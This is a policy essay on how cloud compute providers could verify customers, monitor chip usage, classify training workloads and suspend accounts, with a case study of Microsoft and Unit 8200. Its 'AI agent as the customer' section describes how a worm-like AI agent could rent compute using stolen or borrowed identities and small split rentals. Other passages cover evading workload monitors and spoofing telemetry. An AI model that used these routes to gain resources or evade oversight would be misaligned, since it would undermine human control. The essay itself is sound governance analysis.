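In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had mandated the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The revocation left his Order 13984 in force, so the department could still have finalized the provisions on identity checks and barring accounts, but it has not. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to *Closing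 the Remote Access Loop*, a short article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Some members of Congress have tried to revive the idea. Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), a Democrat, introduced a bill in January that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require identity checks on all foreign customers. Providers would also have to inform the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about any customer with links to certain foreign entities.

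The bill's title refers to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres, but the bill would bar a customer only if the department found that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity. If a Chinese military laboratory trained a model without engaging in such activity, the intelligence agencies would learn of it, but the bill would not stop the training.

For now, the closest thing to a duty to check who customers are is a by-product of export control. Under the November 2026 rule, companies that send advanced chips to a foreign data centre should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

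### Checking everyone or only the largest

Most of the companies that commented in 2021 expected identity checks to be expensive. Akin called the 2024 version of the rule a "substantial new compliance regime". The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of the services covered made no sense and that the rule didn't say clearly enough what a "risk-based" programme would require. Other companies had asked for that flexibility in 2021. Vague rules hurt small providers most, because they can't afford lawyers to interpret them.

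Privacy was another worry, particularly for providers subject to European data protection law. The article in Issues in Science and Technology replies that an identity check reveals nothing about what customers store or run in the cloud, and that nobody regards similar checks by banks as surveillance. The first claim is right, but the 2024 rule would have required more than an identity check. Providers would have had to record the IP address, date and time whenever someone used or administered a foreign customer's account, and a few months of these records would show a good deal about where and when people work. The second claim is less convincing, because financial institutions file millions of confidential reports a year on customers who may never learn of them.

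The most damaging objection is that the checks would miss the people they are meant to catch. Some commenters told the department that malicious hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. A hacker with a stolen passport scan and a stolen card can open a small account under someone else's name, and the provider's records will then point investigators to the victim. Other commenters predicted that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US. The department responded by letting companies design checks to suit their size and risks, and by exempting those with a good enough programme for detecting abuse. With that exemption, the department partly concedes the first objection, since exempt providers can watch what customers do instead of establishing who they are.

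Limiting the checks to very large customers solves most of these problems. A provider with twenty such customers can spend weeks on each, and its millions of other customers keep their privacy. Stolen identities are also much less useful for a large order. Someone who rents thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract and move millions of dollars through a bank, and the longer this takes, the greater the chance that the victim or the bank notices. The remaining danger is a front company with its own bank account and a cooperative nominee. It doesn't need to steal an identity, and a provider can expose it only through a slow investigation that it couldn't carry out for every customer.

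The case for a high threshold is therefore strong if the aim is to find out who is training the most powerful models. But a high threshold does little about hackers, who were the reason for the 2024 rule. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also miss the applicant, whose hidden owner and unexplained purpose are what an identity check should uncover. A sensible provider would probably set its own threshold lower than the government's, perhaps at the point where its sales staff have to negotiate a contract anyway and can easily ask a few more questions.

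### The customer behind the customer

All of these checks begin with whoever signs the contract, who may be renting on behalf of someone else. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, although US export controls prevented it from buying such chips directly. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, and obtained the service through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the university's use of the chips came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

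Even the most careful check of an intermediary can confirm that it is a real company with real owners and reveal nothing about the university. The threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would not have helped either. They set it near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost $50 million by an estimate they cite, and the university had paid $28,000. Even if Amazon had known everything, it would have had no legal duty to refuse, because export rules at the time covered the chips but not remote access to them.

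The 2024 rule would have given US resellers the same duties as other US providers. Providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes. A provider that saw evidence that a foreign reseller was failing to do so would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. This would have given resellers a strong reason to keep proper records, though cutting off a careless reseller would also have cut off all of its honest customers.

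However, the reseller would mostly have kept those customers' names to itself. The provider would have received a description of the reseller's procedures and a count of unverified accounts, and would have learned about a particular customer only if that customer trained a very large model. The i2Coalition reasonably complained that the rule ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. If a company in China holds the university's name, neither Amazon nor an American court can easily obtain it. For orders above a certain size, a provider could instead require resellers by contract to name the final user and let the provider verify the name. Resellers may well resist this, since a provider that knows who their customers are can offer those customers a lower price.

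### An AI agent as the customer

In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Egan and Heim raised the possibility of a customer being an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. They imagined a model that behaved like a computer worm and sought more computing power to copy itself. They wrote that providers should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

Often an AI agent rents chips on a company's account, in which case the company is the customer and pays the bill. Identifying the customer is harder when the agent isn't acting for any person or company. The 2024 rule defined a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with a provider, and an AI agent is neither. It has no date of birth, certificate of incorporation or beneficial owner, so a provider that applied the rule properly would have had to turn it away.

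An agent that could rent computing by itself might also be able to obtain an identity. It could use a stolen login, and the provider's records would show an established customer with valid documents. It could also pay someone to open an account with their own genuine passport, which would give the provider no reason to look further. To catch either, the provider would need to check again after opening the account, for instance by phoning a known contact at the customer when its usage suddenly rises. That check fails if the person who answers is part of the arrangement.

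Checking customers' identities only above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not hinder an AI agent trying to copy itself. The agent would need enough chips to run a model, which takes far fewer than training one, and it could rent them in small lots from several providers. Checking every account, however small, would at least force the agent to steal or borrow a human identity before renting any chips.

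## What a provider can see of a customer's computing

If the applicant's representative finally answers and the papers look genuine, the provider may switch on the 4,000 chips. It can then measure what the chips do and compare that with the "research" the applicant said they were for.

### From the bill to the code

Billing records are the least intrusive source of information about a customer's computing. Every provider keeps them, and they show how many chips the customer has, of what type, and for how long. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet while it is running, whereas a chatbot service exchanges text with its users all day. Heavy traffic to another data centre might mean that machines there are working on the same job.

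Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, mainly to keep their clusters running properly. Power use shows whether the chips are working or idle, though it doesn't rise in proportion to the work they do. Traffic shows which machines are working together, and the provider can see this without reading any of the data. The applicant's chips would probably sit in 500 servers of eight chips each. If all 500 exchange data in a steady pattern, they are probably running one large job. Many small jobs are more likely if the servers work in fifty separate groups.

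To see more, a provider needs readings from the chips themselves, such as how busy their cores are and how fast data moves in and out of their memory. Some providers collect these readings, and others could do so with existing tools. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that they often use measurements of clusters and machines to understand customers' workloads and tune their services. Collecting basic readings adds almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine that Nvidia's chips supply as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. More detailed profiling is too slow for routine monitoring. The paper cites one system that adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a job's running time.

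A customer can't normally falsify these readings, because the provider controls the software underneath the customer's own. But some large customers rent "bare metal" machines and control the operating system themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that whoever controls the software that reads the chips can invent the readings or replay those from an innocent job. The paper is concerned with data-centre operators deceiving a regulator, but a bare-metal customer could try the same on its provider. The provider would then have to rely on its power meters and network equipment.

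The customer's code, training data and settings would reveal the most, but providers do not collect them. They design their services so that staff can't normally inspect this material, and they open it only with the customer's permission, to maintain the cluster, or when the law compels them. Unfortunately, a provider would need this material to know what a customer means by "research". Two customers could use the same chips and similar amounts of power, one to train a model that designs drugs and the other to train a model that writes malware.

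Physical measurements can also reveal content if they are fine enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and another that reconstructed users' text from the way a model routed it among its specialised parts. Power readings taken millions of times a second may be detailed enough for this, though readings taken once a second are far too coarse. A provider that promises to respect its customers' privacy should therefore limit both what it measures and how finely.

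### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simplest method needs only the bill, the chip's specifications and one assumption:

*operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% in large training runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

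Heim and colleagues use this method to estimate how many H100s a customer would need to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. They assume 34% utilisation and arrive at about 60,000 chips. That looks too high. Nvidia rates the standard server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs

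989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10²¹ operations,

and the customer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (2.61 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues don't give the peak speed they used, but 60,000 chips at 34% utilisation imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, less than two-thirds of Nvidia's rating. Since the 34% already allows for time lost to waiting, the full rating seems right. A provider that assumed the lower peak would calculate that a customer who had used 38,000 chips for 90 days had performed only about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. It would conclude that the customer was well short of a threshold the customer had in fact just reached.

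The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. Some developers now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia's speed rating is twice as high. At the same utilisation, about 19,000 chips would then be enough. The provider may not know which format a customer uses, because the customer's code sets it.

The provider can still calculate an upper limit on the customer's computing. Even running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, the applicant's 4,000 chips would perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The provider can therefore rule out 10²⁶ operations on these chips from the bill alone, though the applicant may be renting more elsewhere. US export rules count the chips' rated computing power, called total processing performance (TPP), regardless of how heavily the customer uses them.

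The provider can improve the estimate by measuring the chips' utilisation instead of assuming it, or by inferring the number of operations from the data that moves through the chips' memory. The total is still only an upper limit for any one job, because a customer could have used the same 10²⁵ operations on one model, on a dozen failed experiments or on answering questions from the public.

### Telling training from other work

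Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. It is possible because training uses power in a regular cycle. In a typical large run, each chip calculates the model's output for its share of the data (the forward pass) and then how each weight should change (the backward pass). The chips then exchange their results, update the weights and start again. Power is high while they calculate and drops while they communicate, in a cycle that takes about a second. Inference, which needs only the forward pass, lacks this steady cycle because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the system keeps regrouping them. It also takes roughly a third as much energy as training for the same amount of text, because the backward pass needs about twice as much computing as the forward pass.

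The MIT Supercloud dataset of 2022 contains measurements from more than 3,000 workloads on AI chips, and classifiers trained on it were about 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues, who described this work in 2024, doubted that the results would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested only a few types and sizes of hardware.

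Later studies have dealt with some of these doubts. In 2025, Latif and colleagues measured the power that training draws on servers with eight H100s, the sort of machine AI companies rent. Rahman and Tajdari later recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's to the B200, and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. When tested on a chip model left out of its training data, it still identified more than 99% of ordinary jobs correctly. Differences in hardware therefore seem to matter less than Heim and colleagues feared. But Rahman and Tajdari also ran the jobs themselves, on machines with at most eight chips, so the same accuracy may not hold for a customer using 4,000.

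Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much an outsider could tell from electricity use alone. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million samples a second, for five seconds at a time. They could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in their classifier's training data. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because they produce a brief, deep dip in power. A provider is unlikely to fit thousands of these probes when its chips already supply readings that work about as well. The method would be more useful to a regulator that didn't trust the provider.

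Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the same rhythm in a whole facility's power supply. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so they adapted a method that sonar operators use to track vessels by following a drifting tone. In five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. However, the data came from a simulation in which a single job had 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The method also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. All three studies found detection less reliable when someone deliberately disguised the training, though disguise generally made the training slower or less efficient.

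Changes in how developers use computing may be a bigger problem than disguise. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of building advanced models. In it, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Developers may also run this inference on separate chips, which then do only inference even though their output is used to train a model. Some attempts take much longer than others, so the one-second rhythm may be faint or absent.

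Models can now use a great deal of computing during inference to answer a single hard question, and developers use them to write training material for other models. An inference job can therefore be as large as a training run and contribute directly to a new model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference converge, the line between them may no longer be reliable for governance. Compute accounting is less affected because it counts operations of every kind.

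Classification is probably most useful for checking what the customer has said. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider list the few hardware set-ups it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model, and collect examples of different jobs on each. The provider would then ask any customer who wants such a set-up to declare what it will run, and compare the declaration with the measurements. If a customer says it will run a chatbot but its servers' activity repeats every second for six weeks, the provider can ask why. "Research" is too vague to check this way, so the provider should insist on a more specific answer before the contract begins.

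### What confidential computing proves and hides

Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, and confidential computing also protects it while a chip is working on it. The processor keeps code and data in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the machine can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer this, as Lu (2025) describes in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Customers can also keep their own encryption keys. If a customer did both, the provider would have nothing readable to inspect or to hand to the police, but it would still know how many chip-hours the customer used and could measure how much power the chips drew.

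The hardware can also issue a signed statement about what ran inside the sealed area, which a provider or regulator can check without seeing anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did or didn't train on a particular dataset. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and researchers had made less progress with training runs than with audits of finished models.

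A proof of this kind covers only the job that the customer chooses to show. The applicant could prove that it had trained a harmless model on 1,000 chips without disclosing what it ran on the other 3,000. Compute accounting could close that gap. If the provider knows the total number of operations the customer used, and the proven jobs account for nearly all of them, few are left for a hidden job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a proposed security system for AI chips that would support "negative claims", meaning proofs that a customer did not perform certain operations. The system is still at an early stage of design.

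Once such tools work reliably, a provider could reasonably demand proofs from its largest customers. An honest company would reveal only the fact in question, so it would lose little by agreeing, and refusing would be more suspicious than refusing to hand over source code. Until then, a customer may decline because it doesn't want untested software to slow down an expensive job.

### What a provider may look at

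The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it restricts only the government. It doesn't apply to a provider that reads its own usage meters for its own purposes, though the provider still has to respect its contracts and privacy law.

The Fourth Amendment may apply if the provider searches on the government's behalf, because courts then treat the company as a government agent. Lu uses cases about images of child sexual abuse to work out when a company is acting for the government. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they discover them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that companies that chose to scan their users' files were acting for themselves. In one case, Facebook needed only to state that it had an independent business purpose.

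By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report only training they knew about. A law that made them search customers' training data might well make them agents. Providers don't search that data now and have designed their services to avoid doing so, so it would be hard to claim that they were searching for business reasons.

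Appeals courts disagree about whether an official needs a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. An official who opened a customer's files after a provider's classifier flagged a job might learn much more than the provider had, and would probably need a warrant.

Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a third party generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they recorded the numbers a suspect dialled, because he had given them to the phone company, which recorded such information for legitimate business purposes. The Court distinguished the numbers from the contents of the calls. Lower courts have since treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails like dialled numbers. Lu expects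 courts to treat records of how much computing a customer bought and used the same way.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine, so the government can no longer get every kind of business record without a warrant. Police had obtained months of records from phone companies showing where a suspect's phone had been, and the Supreme Court held that they generally need a warrant for this. Such records give an intimate picture of a person's life, and a phone creates them just by being carried.

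*Carpenter* probably wouldn't protect the applicant's usage data. Renting 4,000 chips is a deliberate commercial act, and the records describe machines rather than a person's movements. Most customers this large are companies, and in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court said corporations do not have the same right to privacy as individuals.

Both replies are strong for chip-hours and coarse power readings, but they weaken as the records become more detailed. A log of when named employees sign in reveals something about those employees. Measurements detailed enough to reconstruct text from are hard to distinguish from content. If the company's training data consists of hospital records, the patients have an interest in keeping it private no matter who rents the chips.

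Lu argues that customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in content they encrypt, as a person does in a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such an expectation, because it resembles writing in a foreign language and the Fourth Amendment has never protected people against having their writing translated. His critics reply that, although anyone can learn a language, nobody can guess a modern encryption key. The Supreme Court had not decided the question when Lu wrote, but she takes its recent decisions on mobile phones as a sign that it would give weight to how much sensitive data people now keep in the cloud.

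A provider could ask for the customer's consent to take measurements and share them with the government. Courts are divided over whether people give up Fourth Amendment rights when they accept terms of service that they have probably not read. One appeals court held in 2010 that email users kept these rights even though the provider's terms gave it access to their accounts, while a California court held in 2020 that a Microsoft user had consented to a scan of his files. A customer that rents thousands of chips, however, has lawyers who negotiate the contract, so a court would probably regard its consent as genuine if the contract lists the measurements and says when the provider will give them to the government.

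Lu also considers the First Amendment, which prevents the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome, so a duty to report chip-hours or the date of a training run would probably be upheld. A duty to report whether a customer's model could help hackers is more doubtful, because the provider would have to make a judgement without seeing the code and data it needs. Lu accepts that a scheme confined to usage data would be less useful to regulators, because what is easy to measure doesn't always indicate danger.

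She also argues that forcing providers to write software to break their own encryption would be compelled speech. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and Apple argued similarly in 2016, when the FBI demanded software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved the question. Other scholars reply that code is not protected speech when it merely performs a function. A government might be able to avoid the dispute by restricting who may rent confidential computing on a very large scale, since a limit on sales would not require providers to write any code.

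## From a red flag to a cut-off

Suppose the applicant's papers pass, and its representative now says more specifically that it will train many small models for drug research. The provider switches on the 4,000 chips. In the sixth week, all 500 servers start exchanging data in one steady pattern, which looks more like a single large training run. The provider now has a red flag about a customer that pays $192,000 a day, at $2 per chip-hour.

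### The order of steps

There is no general rule for how a compute provider should get from a red flag to a decision, but a sensible sequence borrows heavily from banks. The provider reviews the case internally, questions the customer, places a temporary hold if the risk calls for one, and then decides. After that, it reports to the authorities if the law requires it or the facts justify it, and either restores the service or closes the account.

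The internal review comes first because it takes little effort and the customer may never notice it. Engineers check that the readings are accurate, and someone compares them with the contract and the rest of the customer's file. If doubts remain, the provider asks the customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank asking about a suspicious transaction, and suggest that a customer could show that it had trained several smaller models instead of one large one. The question should be specific, because "What changed on Monday?" is harder to answer vaguely than "What are you using our chips for?" The applicant might reply that its small models had worked badly and it had decided to train a big one. That would be legal, although the applicant should have told the provider about the change.

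Asking warns a guilty customer, who can copy the weights and leave before the provider decides anything. The provider could block large transfers out of the cluster while it waits for an answer, since it already meters that traffic. The job would keep running, so an honest customer would lose very little.

Some red flags justify cutting a customer off without first asking for an explanation. If the customer's machines are attacking a hospital's network, the provider should disconnect them first and ask questions afterwards. If the law forbids the service outright, the customer's purpose makes no difference, and the provider only needs to check that it has identified the customer correctly.

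When a customer gives a harmless explanation for a red flag, the provider should record the explanation so that another analyst doesn't ask the same question when the pattern triggers the flag again.

### Where signals come from

The evidence needed to settle a suspicion depends mostly on where the signal came from. Doubts about identity, raised for example by an undisclosed owner or a passport that doesn't match, require documents from the customer or an independent source. These doubts rarely become more urgent with time, so the provider can wait for the documents before granting access to its chips, an option it loses once the customer is using them.

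A payment signal might be an unknown trading company paying the customer's bill. A contract between the two companies, or a letter from an investor who can prove their identity, would usually explain it. Some payment signals concern only whether the provider will be paid, and a deposit resolves those.

Usage is the hardest to interpret, because the provider sees the activity but not the reason for it. The provider can usually find out by phone whether a sudden jump comes from a change of plans or a stolen login. If the job doesn't match what the customer declared, the customer can explain and offer training logs as evidence. Heim and colleagues also want providers to track how fast a customer uses computing, as well as the total, because a developer could start training a model with one provider and finish with another. Each provider's total would stay below the threshold, but each would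 see the customer computing at the rate of a very large run and couldn't resolve the suspicion from its own records.

A provider that receives a government notice has to find out what kind it is. If it is a court order or a listing that prohibits the service, the provider only has to check that the document is genuine and that the name refers to its customer. A tip from an investigator is evidence like any other, and the investigator may want the account kept open. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also publishes red flags for companies that export chips.

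Outside reports come from journalists, victims of an attack, or other companies. They can contain facts that the provider cannot discover itself, but they can also be mistaken or come from a rival. The provider therefore needs supporting evidence from its own records.

### What the provider can do short of closure

Heim and colleagues list several responses milder than a complete cut-off, including fines. The main ones differ a good deal in how much they would harm an innocent customer.

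| Measure | Speed | Can the provider undo it? | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Depends on the customer | Nothing to undo | None directly |
| Fewer chips or slower access | Minutes to hours | Yes, if it keeps the chips free | Public services may slow down |
| Stopping one job | Minutes | Usually, if the job saves its progress | Users of that job |
| Suspending the account | Minutes | Yes, while it keeps the data and chips | Everyone who relies on the customer's services |
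| Closing the account | At once, or after a notice period | Often not, once it deletes the data | The same, for longer |

The harm a cut-off does to third parties depends mainly on whether the customer is training a model or running one. Large training jobs regularly save their progress, so a job paused for two days can resume from nearly the same point, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. But if the chips are running a model that a hospital uses to read scans, the hospital will notice within seconds. Since a provider can often tell training from inference, it can justify pausing training on weaker evidence than it would need to interrupt a live service.

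A hold is also harder to reverse if the provider rents the idle chips to someone else, because the customer then has to wait for capacity after getting its login back. For a large customer, a fair hold means reserving its chips. This costs the provider money if it doesn't charge for them, but the cost gives it a reason to finish its review quickly.

### Cutting off an account or a model

Cutting off an account is easy because the account is in the provider's own system. The provider issued the login and knows which machines it assigned to the customer, so it can revoke the login and switch off the machines without knowing what the customer was doing.

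A model is much harder to single out, because its weights sit on the customer's rented storage, where the customer can give them any name and may have encrypted them. Suppose a court orders the provider to stop a stolen model, and the customer is running it on 40 of its 500 rented servers. The provider can see that those 40 are running inference, but so are 200 others with similar power readings. It could search the files for an exact copy of the stolen weights, but that would mean reading the customer's data, and a little further training changes the weights enough to defeat the search.

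The provider must either ask the applicant which servers run the model or switch off all 240. This problem affects proposals to disable a model that behaves like a computer worm, an example Heim and colleagues use. They suggest that blocking single models may become possible with more technical work. For now, the provider can stop a worm only by also stopping everything else that runs on the same machines, and it can't stop copies that have reached another company's servers.

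### What the contracts allow

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, last updated its standard customer agreement in June 2026. Under it, AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or others to liability, or "could be fraudulent". Material breach and unpaid bills are also grounds. Because of the word "could", AWS can act on some kinds of suspicion without showing that the customer did anything wrong. A hidden owner is not a listed ground, but AWS may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A customer with 90 days of work to do could finish a third of it in that time.

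AWS may terminate an agreement immediately if it has suspended the customer and the problem remains after 30 days or cannot be remedied. It may also do so to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". Because a request is enough, an official with no power to order an account closed can ask AWS to close it, and AWS may do so under the agreement.

A cut-off can severely harm an innocent customer. After an ordinary termination, AWS promises not to delete the customer's data for 30 days and to let the customer retrieve it if it has paid its bills. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. The customer still owes fees during a suspension, though AWS may waive them. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable service, and it generally caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous twelve months. A customer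 that rents thousands of chips can probably negotiate better terms.

AWS gives customers a chance to fix some problems. Under its service terms, AWS notifies customers when it reasonably believes that their stored content breaks the law or its terms, and it may ask them to remove the content. In the Beijing region, which the Chinese company Sinnet operates, customers have two business days to comply.

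Microsoft promised more restraint in its terms of February 2025. Under those terms, it may suspend a service for a breach of its acceptable use policy "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and it must give reasonable notice unless it believes an immediate suspension is required. The August 2026 version of the policy prohibits cryptocurrency mining, so an unusual pattern of chip use can itself be evidence of a breach.

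According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, if Google suspends a project's sole owner, it suspends the project too. The project's running jobs shut down, and everyone who works on it loses access. A company could therefore lose a training run because Google suspects one employee. Google emails the project's owners and offers tools for regaining access, but having a second owner is a sensible precaution.

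### Why most flags are wrong

A provider with thousands of customers will want software to raise flags, and may also want the software to suspend accounts. Whether automatic suspension is reasonable depends on how rare violations are.

Take 10,000 large workloads, of which 20 break a rule, and a test that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. These numbers are invented, but a 95% test would be a good one. It flags 19 of the 20 offenders. It also flags 5% of the 9,980 innocent workloads, which is 499. The share of flags that are correct is

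19 ÷ (19 + 499) ≈ 3.7%.

If a provider suspended every flagged workload, it would therefore stop 26 innocent customers for each offender. Similarly, only about one in 25 bank alerts led to a report in the 2018 survey of large American banks.

Repeating the test makes wrongful suspensions more likely if a single flag is enough to suspend a customer. If a provider runs the test every month and its errors are independent from month to month, an innocent customer has a 46% chance of at least one false flag in a year. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, and they were considering false reports to a regulator, which usually do less damage than suspensions.

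A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes. Suppose the provider applies another test, also 95% accurate, to the 518 flagged workloads. About 18 of the 19 offenders fail it, and so do about 25 of the 499 innocent customers. The share of correct flags rises from under 4% to

18 ÷ (18 + 25) ≈ 42%.

But one more offender gets away, so the provider now misses two of the 20. Only 18 of the 43 remaining cases (42%) are offenders, so suspending all 43 customers would still hit more innocent customers than guilty ones. However, 43 cases are few enough for people to look closely at each.

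This works only if the checks are independent. If half of the 499 innocent customers run unusual software that causes false flags on both tests, those 250 or so fail the second test as well, along with about 12 of the others, and only about 6% of flags are then correct. A second classifier trained on the same power readings may well have this problem. Documents about the customer's ownership, or the training logs it supplies, are a better second check because the software's quirks don't affect them.

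Automatic suspension is still defensible when a login is suddenly used to attack other customers, because the harm is immediate and the provider can check its own network records within minutes. A brief automatic hold may also be justified if the suspected harm is so grave that stopping one offender outweighs wrongly suspending 26 customers for an hour. Closing 26 accounts because one customer failed to file a form would not be justified. For most flags, software should start a review and leave the decision to a person.

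The pattern in the applicant's sixth week is weak evidence on its own. The applicant's reluctance to name its owner makes the flag more worrying, but privacy-minded start-ups are also reluctant. The provider has enough evidence to ask a pointed question and perhaps to block large transfers, but not enough to close the account.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft went through much of this sequence with Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit of the Israeli military whose identity as a customer nobody doubted. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts a press investigation, which found that the unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's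 calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

After public criticism, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military and announced in May 2025 that, based on what it knew at the time, it had kept its human rights commitments. The Guardian published its investigation with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call on 6 August. On 15 August, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* that the company had opened an "urgent" external inquiry.

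Microsoft announced the result on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company's standard terms prohibited the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He wrote that Microsoft did not open customers' content in this type of investigation and had not done so here. The reviewers instead looked at Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

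These records could confirm that a lot of data was in the right place and that the customer used AI services, but they could hardly show that the data consisted of phone calls. Microsoft depended on the journalists for that. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from accessing. The reporting and the business records were two checks with different weaknesses. The May review shows how little a provider may learn when it starts without outside information.

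Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its relationship with the Israeli military and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the investigation had reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to the unit, which presumably made a partial cut-off easier. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Microsoft told Israeli officials of its findings late in the week before the announcement. Smith wrote that the review was still under way.

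The decision came 50 days after the Guardian's article, but the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Guardian extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the military's operational capabilities had not been damaged. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but their account fits the reported transfer.

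Microsoft could probably have prevented this by freezing the data on 6 August, but that would have locked a military out of its own intelligence files during a war, on the basis of a newspaper article. The slower course was easier to defend but achieved less. It did stop Microsoft from taking part, which seems to have been the company's main aim. Smith said the goal was to ensure compliance with Microsoft's own terms.

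Critics of Israel's surveillance thought the decision was overdue or didn't go far enough. The Quaker organisation AFSC pointed out in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* that Microsoft had reversed its position of a few months earlier. Amnesty International wanted governments to put pressure on Israel too. Some Israeli reporters, by contrast, described the decision as the first time a major American technology company had "openly imposed sanctions on Israel".

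Berger has some sympathy with both complaints. He doubts that courts or officials will restrain an intelligence agency in wartime, so he sees value in a company that can refuse. But he asks where such refusals would end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, it should perhaps also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel. He also expects security agencies to avoid private providers if sudden cut-offs become common, and the providers would then have no services to withhold from them.

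### California's shutdown duty

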